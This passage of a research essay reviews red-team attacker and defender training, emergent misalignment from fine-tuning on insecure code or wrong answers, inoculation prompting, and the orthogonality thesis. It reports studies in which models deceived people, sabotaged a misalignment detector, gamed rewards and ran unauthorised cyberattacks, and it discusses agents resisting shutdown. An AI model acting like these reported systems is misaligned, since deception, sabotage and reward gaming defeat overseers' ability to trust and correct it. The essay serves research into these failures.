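| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters. An attacker can also choose whichever method needs the least compute, so the templates are a better measure of the larger model's practical security than the gradient search is.

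General capability, unlike computing power, may help attackers and targets about equally. In the formula of Panfilov and colleagues, an attack's success depends on the gap between the attacker's and target's scores, so equal gains on the formula's scale cancel out. This is partly an assumption of the formula. A model already in use also does not improve as new attackers appear, and the researchers warn that better open models will increase the risk to existing systems.

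### Defenders that catch up

Training against a strong attacker can make up much of the difference. In Canale's analysis of the spam task, all 16 training runs against the gradient-based attack reached the 10% target. No model trained against random token strings reached it against the gradient-based attack on any of the four tasks.

Paulus and colleagues found large gains when they ran attacks directly on their finished AdvGame defender, instead of using a fixed set of prompts. The table shows attack success rates on the Qwen model:

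| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP, which explores several lines of attack | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Gradient-based search | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame was trained to stop attacks in readable language, and it did much better against those than against gradient-based search, where Self-RedTeam slightly outperformed it.

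OpenAI's production models have improved quickly too. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on their hardest direct-injection test as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. That progress relied partly on GPT-Red, which was expensive to train.

These results show that defenders can overtake particular attackers, but not that they would stay ahead. Researchers beat the hardened Go programs by training new attackers against them, and neither team reports doing this with its finished defender.

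### Is the sign responsible?

A goal and its opposite often differ in how hard they are to reach, but reversing the sign of the reward isn't necessarily the cause. One way to check is to keep the two rewards opposed and change the rules of the contest.

Suppose that each attempt still succeeds with probability 0.05%, but every failed attempt now carries a 1% chance that the defender notices and locks the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

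0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.01) ≈ 4.8%

With unlimited independent attempts and no lockout, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. Its goal is the same with or without a lockout, so its original advantage came from being able to fail without consequence.

The order of play is another asymmetry in the task that can give one side an advantage. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of prompt-injection defences, notes that the attacker always moves last against a deployed filter, and that the strongest defences instead restrict where an agent's tools may get their inputs. In Go, both players have the same winning condition, yet the advantage moved to whichever side was still learning.

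*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) finds that safety training is easier to undo than to instil because models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. The pull is toward the earlier training, whatever that contained. The easier direction therefore depends on where the model starts rather than on the sign, as with the uneven reference model in the earlier KL example. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a theory in which the pull grows with the amount of data, and pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training. If the theory is right, a model pretrained mostly on careful refusals should be harder to make harmful than to make safe again.

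Models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested with their refusals removed still attacked poorly, so the fact that a restraint is easy to remove also doesn't indicate how easily a model can learn to attack.

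## Does inverting one reward change the rest of a model's behaviour?

Inverting one reward can change the rest of a model's behaviour. Training a language model to do one narrow task badly sometimes makes it hostile or dishonest on unrelated subjects. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a developer can invert one goal without affecting the rest of the model. But how far the bad behaviour spreads depends heavily on context, and it spreads less when the training text makes clear that someone asked for it.

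### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered the effect by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole it doesn't mention.

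The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, told a bored user to take expired medication and wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers like these 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger one. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named this "emergent misalignment". Misalignment means acting against the values and goals the developers intended.

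They also trained models on altered data to find the cause. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by one of the researchers, gives the results:

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Secure code | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a stated reason | Almost no misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost no misalignment |
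| Insecure code only when a trigger appears | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |

The second row is the most informative. The assistant's code there is just as insecure as in the original experiment, so insecure code alone can't cause the change.

The third row shows that emergent misalignment is not just a loss of safety training. The model trained on unrequested insecure code still refused most harmful requests. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, also became misaligned, so the effect can't depend on reversing that training.

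Evans suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write such code, so each example makes the model slightly more malicious. A model that was malicious only when coding would fit the data equally well, but no example trains the model against malice elsewhere.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant hides a security hole in its code half the time, and a helpful one leaves a hole 5% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three examples raise the chance to about 50%. If the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of assistant supply it equally often, and the chance stays at 0.1%. Training by gradient steps doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation fits the different results for requested and unrequested insecure code.

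### Rewarding wrong answers

Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples and didn't invert a reward. OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), came closer to doing so. It first showed that imitating wrong answers in any of eight other fields, such as health, law or car maintenance, also causes broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

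Researchers then used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, in four fields. One grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. In many of the fields, models rewarded for inaccuracy became misaligned on unrelated questions.

This rules out one explanation of the earlier result, that the model picked up other traits of the language model whose insecure code it imitated. A grader supplies only a number, so it gives the model no writer to imitate. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

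In the reinforcement learning experiments, a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, trained without safety data, became substantially more misaligned than the standard version. Safety training made no meaningful difference in the imitation experiments with GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

### Personas inside the model

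To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to concepts people can recognise. The team picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.

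The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as fictional villains, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them. These characters also have other bad habits, which then appear in the model's other behaviour. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of some of the retrained o3-mini models.

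The experiments that added and subtracted features are good evidence that the toxic persona helps cause the misalignment. It isn't the whole cause, because no single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour in any retrained model.

### How easily the change reverses

Further training on good answers reversed most of the change. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code had a misalignment score of 17.7%, which fell to 0.1% after 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5% after 35 steps. Creating the misalignment had taken 6,000 examples, so reversing it took much less data in this case.

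Later work casts some doubt on such quick recoveries. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples also seemed to remove misalignment almost at once. Much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length in the training data. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. OpenAI's experiments were different, so this doesn't refute their result, but it is a reason to check for the same problem.

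### Misalignment without an inverted reward

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people about its goals. When asked to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

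The model was still learning to raise its score, and nobody had inverted the reward, but it was learning to do so by means its developers would normally forbid. This suggests that the training's effect on other behaviour depends more on what kind of assistant would behave as the training encourages than on whether the reward is inverted.

Even fine-tuning on odd but harmless data can make a model give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on strange aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological ones. Neither dataset contained malicious content. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.01% after training on insecure code.

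A larger Anthropic experiment found severe misalignment in a narrower range of situations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to get a high score, which the original model never did. But it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, or where bad behaviour would bring no reward. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

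In this case, the change is better described as a willingness to do harmful things for a high score, which ordinary tests of behaviour could easily miss. Reward hacking therefore doesn't always make a model harmful in general.

### Changed character or lost ability?

A model that gives dangerous medical advice may be malicious or may have become worse at medicine, and OpenAI's tests help to separate the two. With the toxic persona added, GPT-4o recommended illegal actions in 54% of the relevant tests but gave no wrong answers in the factual ones. A feature linked to sarcasm produced factual errors 22% of the time. Models retrained on wrong advice recommended illegal actions and made factual errors, often at much higher rates.

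The o3-mini models also became less coherent as reinforcement learning went on, so Wang and colleagues tested versions from earlier in training, when fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent. In the experiments with odd preferences, 282 of the aesthetic model's 1,200 answers failed the coherence test. That model had lost some ability to answer sensibly, and a small share of its coherent answers were misaligned.

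A model's character can also change without any measurable loss of ability. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The retrained model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, matched the original's. The insecure-code model had scored lower, at 47.4%, but a lower score is ambiguous because a model can fail through either ignorance or dishonesty.

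In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently, and they warn that lost capability can look like misalignment on the usual tests.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

If bad behaviour spreads because it was unrequested, a developer could limit the spread by adding a request for it to the training data, a method called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), using mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model usually answered in English once the instruction was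 removed, but still often used capitals.

They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Misalignment fell substantially in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, and they were not significantly worse at following general instructions than models trained without the added instruction. An irrelevant instruction did not help, and neither did one that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it.

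The researchers propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in four other settings, without much loss of the skills they wanted the models to learn. Their paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, reports that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This finding fits the proposed explanation.

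Inoculation also worked in Anthropic's reward-hacking study. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. Anthropic has since adopted the technique to train Claude.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

None of these remedies reliably removes the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues asked retrained models the usual questions, then asked them again with cues from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

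| Training | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Retraining on 10,000 conversations removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue. The other remedy, mixing the same kinds of data together, hid most of it instead of removing it. The result for requested code also needs qualifying, as the third row shows, although the effect was small in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

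Inoculated models have the same weakness, and the cue doesn't have to be the original instruction. Some models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". It helped to have the model write its own training examples or to include reasoning in them. After GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers from examples with an inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when it saw that prompt again. The rate was 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written the examples itself. In a similar experiment, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples included the reasoning behind each false answer. Both factors may have contributed to Anthropic's success, because its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout.

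*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default, but that prompts can still bring it back. Prompts were more likely to do so if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training.

One network can have two dispositions and show one or the other depending on the context. A model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

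Developers can try to use this by tagging bad text during early training and leaving the tag out when people use the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests the idea with an invented "quarantine" token in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The finished model's misalignment score was 0.21 without the tag and 0.51 with it. The tag steers the model imprecisely, since the score without it is still well above zero and telling the model that it was *not* in quarantine often brought out the bad behaviour too.

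### What this means for red-team attackers

A red-team attacker is told to attack, so its training resembles the requested-code experiment more than the original one. A helpful assistant might also write an attack if a safety team asked for it. Self-RedTeam has a further safeguard because it also trains the same model to defend, which adds the pressure against general malice that Evans found missing from the insecure-code data.

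Researchers have measured some of what happens outside the attacker's role. The Self-RedTeam models became safer as defenders, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4o's:

| Training | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| None | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 37.7% |
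| Self-play with ordinary conversations | 38.1% |

Self-play alone made the model much less useful, but training it only as a defender reduced its usefulness almost as much, so learning to attack explains little of the loss. The private reasoning is a more likely cause, since the model trained without it did not become less useful. Adding ordinary conversations to the training also prevented the loss in this model, though a Llama model trained that way still had its score fall from 24.7% to 21.4%.

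These results provide little evidence about the model's character. The study's main benchmarks cover refusals, harmless requests, instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge, but not the open-ended questions that exposed emergent misalignment, such as what the model wishes for. Good refusal scores don't rule out that kind of misalignment, because the insecure-code model also refused most harmful requests.

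Wallace and colleagues report that examples or general guidance can easily steer GPT-Red's choice of attack. This is evidence that the model can be controlled within its role, but not that it behaves well outside it. Its training included ordinary tasks as a precaution, but the mixed-data results suggest that these could also hide misalignment until the model encounters a situation resembling an attack exercise. Keeping GPT-Red separate from deployed models limits the harm if that has happened. Paulus and colleagues, who worry about defenders having attack skills, similarly recommend keeping trained attackers in controlled settings for authorised testing.

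Researchers could test the attackers more directly by training two copies of a model on the same attacks, with instructions that state the role given to only one copy. They could then ask both copies the open-ended questions, with and without wording from the attack exercises. If the inoculation results apply here, the copy trained without instructions should show more misalignment on the plain questions, while the other might show it mainly when the questions include the attack wording.

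## What do these cases show about whether intelligence and goals are independent?

The cases show that one training method can produce skilled systems for opposed tasks. This is evidence against the idea that skill pushes every system toward the same goal, at least at the levels of ability tested so far. It gives much weaker support to the idea that intelligence could go with almost any goal, because a goal and its opposite are closely related, and a reward used in training may not become the trained system's own goal.

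### What the orthogonality thesis claims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine that cared only about counting the grains of sand on a beach could still be extremely intelligent.

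The orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, he says, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or could have a desire strong enough to override them.

Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent.

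What remains is easy to confuse with claims about what developers can build or what training will produce:

| Claim about a goal G | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some possible agent is highly intelligent and has goal G (weak form) | Proof that no efficient agent could have G |
| Such an agent need be no less efficient than one that is paid to pursue G (strong form) | A handicap that comes from wanting G for its own sake |
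| Developers could build such an agent with realistic resources | Repeated failure by well-equipped developers |
| Current training will produce agents with goal G | Trained agents that turn out to have other goals |

Arbital explains the strong form by imagining aliens who offer to pay people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. If the strong form is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out just as well.

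The orthogonality thesis covers only the first two rows. Bostrom notes that even people who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might find it hard to give it a chosen goal. The fact that an intelligent agent could have a particular hostile goal is also no reason to expect it, just as nobody should expect a shuffled pack of cards to come out in perfect order merely because it could.

Armstrong defends the weak form by listing what its opponents would have to accept. If no efficient agent could have goal G, then even a society with huge resources and a million years to work on it could not design one, and no possible reinforcement learning scheme could produce one. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Developers could connect it to a less capable agent with goal G, which would query the oracle about the results of each action and pick the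 one that best served G. Together, the two would be a superintelligent agent with goal G.

Armstrong also constructs an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart one particular agent. He offers it as a way to extend the range of goals that people could give an AI. A model trained to attack a particular defender is a narrow, real example of one.

### The argument from inverted objectives

The experiments with opposed goals suggest an argument for orthogonality based on evidence:

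1. The same procedure produces capable systems for a goal and for its negative.
2. The two systems are about equally capable.
3. There is nothing special about these goals.
4. Capability therefore does not constrain an agent's goals.

These cases support the claim about the procedure well, except for the word "negative". AlphaZero-style training produces competent players of both Hex and Misère Hex, where the winning condition is exactly reversed. But AdvGame swaps the attacker's targets instead of negating the defender's reward, and the drug-design researchers reversed only one part of their score. If the exact negative of a goal is easy to satisfy, such as a reward for programs that fail their tests, training would produce a system with little skill. The procedure works when the opposite goal also takes skill to reach, and people often had to adjust the goals to meet that condition.

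It is hard to establish that two systems trained toward opposite goals are equally capable, because their tasks have no common scale. Winning against the other system isn't a reliable measure, since the Go adversary beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. The best evidence comes from pairs that start from the same weights, such as the helpful and sneaky provers. But these pairs acquired their shared knowledge before either goal was introduced, so the results don't show that systems trained toward either goal from the beginning would become equally capable.

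The weak form of the thesis requires only that both systems be highly capable, not that they be equally capable. The strong form allows some goals to be harder to achieve than others, and rules out only an extra handicap from having the goal. An attacker may need less computing than a defender because it can tolerate failure, but this doesn't refute the strong form, since a person paid to defend would face the same difficulty.

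The weakest premise is that these goals are typical of goals in general. Pursuing a goal takes the same concepts as pursuing its opposite. Attackers and defenders, for example, both have to recognise harmful answers. A program that can compute a score also needs only one more instruction to compute the score's negative. If an AI can be trained toward one goal, it is therefore less surprising that it can be trained toward the opposite goal than toward an unrelated one. Programs can also score these goals automatically, which they can't do for much of what people care about.

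A better test would train copies of the same starting model, with the same method and amount of computing, toward many largely unrelated goals, including some that no person would plausibly have. If the resulting models did equally well on separate tests of general ability, this would support the premise much better than more experiments with opposite goals.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion would claim more than they support. Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent systems that people might build. Under "convergence", all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", there would be large categories of goals that none of them could have. Capable systems with opposite goals are evidence against convergence, but they leave incompleteness open, because other goals might still be unreachable. Convergence could also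 begin at a level of general intelligence that nobody has tested.

Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who cared about a goal would try to stop their system from drifting away from it, and convergence would require nearly all of them to fail. He finds incompleteness more plausible. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Chess programs have long been better than the best human players without doing so, but this is poor evidence about general intelligence, because a program limited to chess has no information about hunger.

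### Whose goal does the attacker have?

A safety team runs the red-team attacker, so one could object that the attacker's goal isn't really opposed to the defender's. A similar objection came up for chess programs, because both sides have the goal "I win".

The developers' purpose alone is weak evidence about the model's final goal. A model that had learned to seek harmful answers for their own sake would seek them whether its developers' intentions were good or bad. The objection is more serious if the model attacks only because someone asked it to. A helpful assistant would attack or defend when told to, with the same final goal of doing what it is asked. Opposite rewards would then have taught it two tasks without giving it two final goals.

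Armstrong answers a similar worry with the example of a person held at gunpoint, who will work hard at whatever the gunman demands without becoming less intelligent. If designers built both the threat and the worker into one system, the whole system would pursue the gunman's goal. Similarly, a model with a standing instruction to attack is a system that uses its intelligence to make defenders fail.

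These cases are enough to support the weak form of the independence claim, which is about what some possible system could pursue. They are less helpful for predicting what a trained model will do once the instruction to attack is gone. To find out, researchers would have to test whether an attacker keeps attacking when the safety team no longer wants it to.

### Rewards and learned goals

The argument also assumes that a system trained on a reward adopts that reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, caution against this assumption, citing an earlier essay by Turner. Reward supplies the gradients that change the network, and so influences how it behaves in new situations, but this doesn't ensure that the network will keep seeking reward in situations unlike its training.

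The gradient formula given earlier helps explain why. In it, the reward only sets how strongly training favours each action. The policy takes only the situation as input, and it can earn high rewards without representing reward.

Inverting a reward does not necessarily invert what an agent learns to do. In a hypothetical maze, one agent earns +1 for leaving, and the exit is always behind a red door during training. The agent could learn to look for the exit or for red doors, since both earn the same reward. A second agent gets −1 for leaving, and it could learn to avoid the exit, avoid red doors or stand still. If the exit is then moved behind a blue door, an agent that looks for red doors and an agent that stands still will both stay in the maze, even though they trained on opposite rewards.

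Language models have already read about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen an idea of getting a high score that they already have. The model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments comes closest to having reward as a goal, since it seemed to misbehave only for a higher score. For ordinary attackers and defenders, the experiments don't show whether the model has learned to value the reward, the harm or safety that the reward measures, or obedience, or has learned only a set of habits. Training can also change behavior that the reward doesn't cover, as it did in the models that became misaligned after being rewarded for inaccurate answers.

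### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli get around the question of inner goals by studying choices. They ask whether a decision procedure chooses differently when someone rearranges its utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Let p(X | u) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome from the set X when its utility function is u. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if there is a permutation φ, a fixed way of rearranging the numbers, such that

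if p(A | u) > p(B | u), then p(A | φ·u) < p(B | φ·u)

Whenever the procedure prefers A, the rearrangement makes it prefer B.

Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Here are the choices of an agent that maximises utility and one that minimises it:

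| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser chooses | Minimiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Ghost |

A maximiser that chooses death is retargetable to survival, because swapping the numbers assigned to the ghost and the cherry always makes it survive. A procedure isn't retargetable in this way if it walks into the ghost whatever the numbers are.

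The two agents disagree in every row, yet each survives in four of the six. Minimising u is the same as maximising −u, and the six arrangements of −u also rank each outcome first twice. Reversing the sign therefore can't change the number of rows in which an agent survives, which depends only on the fact that two of the three outcomes require survival.

The general theorem covers larger sets. If n suitable permutations lead from A to B, and no two of them produce the same utility function, then at least n times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The result also holds for agents that choose partly at random but are more likely to pick better outcomes, and for agents that accept any outcome above a threshold.

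Opposite final goals can lead to the same intermediate behaviour. For example, staying alive is useful for most goals because it keeps more outcomes within reach. Bostrom calls this overlap instrumental convergence, and it is one reason he thinks people could predict some of a superintelligent agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. An attacker and a defender might both have reason to avoid being switched off if they both had long-term goals.

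The theorem counts all arrangements equally, but developers choose only a few, and training may not instil the ones they choose. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build AI systems that seek power against human interests.

Retargetability also depends on how capable the algorithm is. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with deadly traps and few rewards. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding it for treasure in other rooms could not redirect it there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better and is probably much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If they are right, improving a training method widens the range of goals it can be used to train for.

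### What flexibility costs

A training method that works for many goals doesn't necessarily produce an agent that can switch between them. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis therefore distinguish independence at design time from independence at run time.

An agent can switch to any goal at run time if its world model, planner and reward function are separate parts. The planner uses the world model to predict the outcome of each course of action and the reward function to rank those outcomes, so replacing the reward function immediately gives the agent a new goal. But planning takes a lot of computation. With ten actions available at each step, looking five steps ahead means comparing 100,000 sequences. A trained policy can choose an action with a single pass through its network because most of the computation happened during training, but that training was for only one reward. The network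 may also discard information that would matter for a different reward.

On this view, making a system's intelligence fully independent of its goals reduces its efficiency, so most efficient systems will have only partial independence. The Hex network that lost every game of Misère Hex is a good example. This criticism doesn't apply to the weak form of the thesis, which requires only one suitable design, but it is relevant to what developers are likely to build.

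Language models are easier to switch between goals because a prompt can change their task without retraining. Self-RedTeam switches a model's role this way. But a prompt can't give a model skills it lacks, so Self-RedTeam trains the model in both roles.

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* addresses the separate practical problem of whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence with a specific goal. It argues that the evidence so far suggests they couldn't. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines only play chess. Each such case is weak evidence that narrow training signals are too poor to produce general ability.

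Its description of language models as poor at understanding images is out of date, but its point about narrow signals still applies. Predicting text from across human writing is a very broad task. GPT-Red suggests a way around the problem. OpenAI started with a general model and then trained it toward a narrow goal, so the general ability didn't have to come from that goal. The engineering question then becomes whether a general model can reliably take on a narrow goal without keeping old goals or picking up unwanted new ones.

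### Goals that change with understanding

Some people hold a position between independence and convergence, which they call "oblique". They think agents' goals change as the agents become more intelligent, but that the agents don't all end up with the same goals.

One argument against independence is that agents describe their goals using concepts, which change as the agents learn. Suppose an agent's goal is to protect all fish. It then learns that lungfish are more closely related to people than to trout, so "fish" isn't a single branch of the family tree. It could protect everything that looks like a fish, only the branch that includes trout, or every descendant of the first fish, which would include people. The original goal doesn't determine which reading is right, and an agent that knew less biology wouldn't have to choose.

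Another argument is that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Consider two agents deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Chance of rain | Gain from umbrella if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second agent | 50% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose one agent gives rain higher odds than another does but minds getting wet proportionally less, and both carry an umbrella. They will also make the same choice after any weather forecast, provided they agree on how reliable it is, because the forecast multiplies each agent's odds of rain by the same factor. Their behaviour therefore can't show whether they have different beliefs and values or the same ones. If there is no unique way to divide an agent into beliefs and values, it is hard to say exactly what it means for intelligence to improve the beliefs without changing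 the values.

This is a problem for interpreting agents more than for building them, since a designer can use either description and get the same behaviour. Inversion also has a clear meaning here, because negating the gains and losses makes both agents leave the umbrella at home.

Defenders of orthogonality reply that an intelligent agent has reason to protect its goals. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that people would die. Bostrom agrees but allows some exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others could trust its promises. The reply works when the agent can tell that its goals would change, but it doesn't help with the fish, where each reading can seem to be the original goal.

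Arbital reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems with limited computing. If so, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false. This could be bad for people, because human-friendly goals might not be among the stable ones.

A comment on the article estimates the effect of a small disadvantage. If two projects compete and their productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two, a project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. The strong form could therefore be slightly false without making much practical difference, although the disadvantage would matter more in a long contest or one with many competitors.

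### Does the thesis fit the wider argument for AI risk?

People who warn that AI could end humanity often combine the orthogonality thesis with the expectation that superintelligent AI would escape human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think both claims are true when suitably interpreted, but argue that they rely on different meanings of "intelligence". The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. To escape control, a system needs general intelligence, including the ability to step outside its task and consider the wider situation.

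Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why the same program could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

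A defender of orthogonality can accept that the program would have this thought but deny that it would act on it. Being turned off makes winning less likely, so any agent that wants to win has reason to take that into account. Whether something matters more than winning depends on a standard of importance, and by the program's own standard winning comes first. Arbital also relies on this distinction between questions of fact and questions of value. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could lack that understanding and still be excellent at planning.

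Müller and Cannon consider this reply and ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible. They still think a system with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

In red-team experiments, Qwen3.5-9B was reluctant to attack at first, but a little training overcame this. The reluctance probably came from earlier safety training, so the result is weak evidence about what a far more intelligent system would conclude from reflection. But a system's objections to a goal would protect people only if they survived training toward that goal, and this model's reluctance did not.
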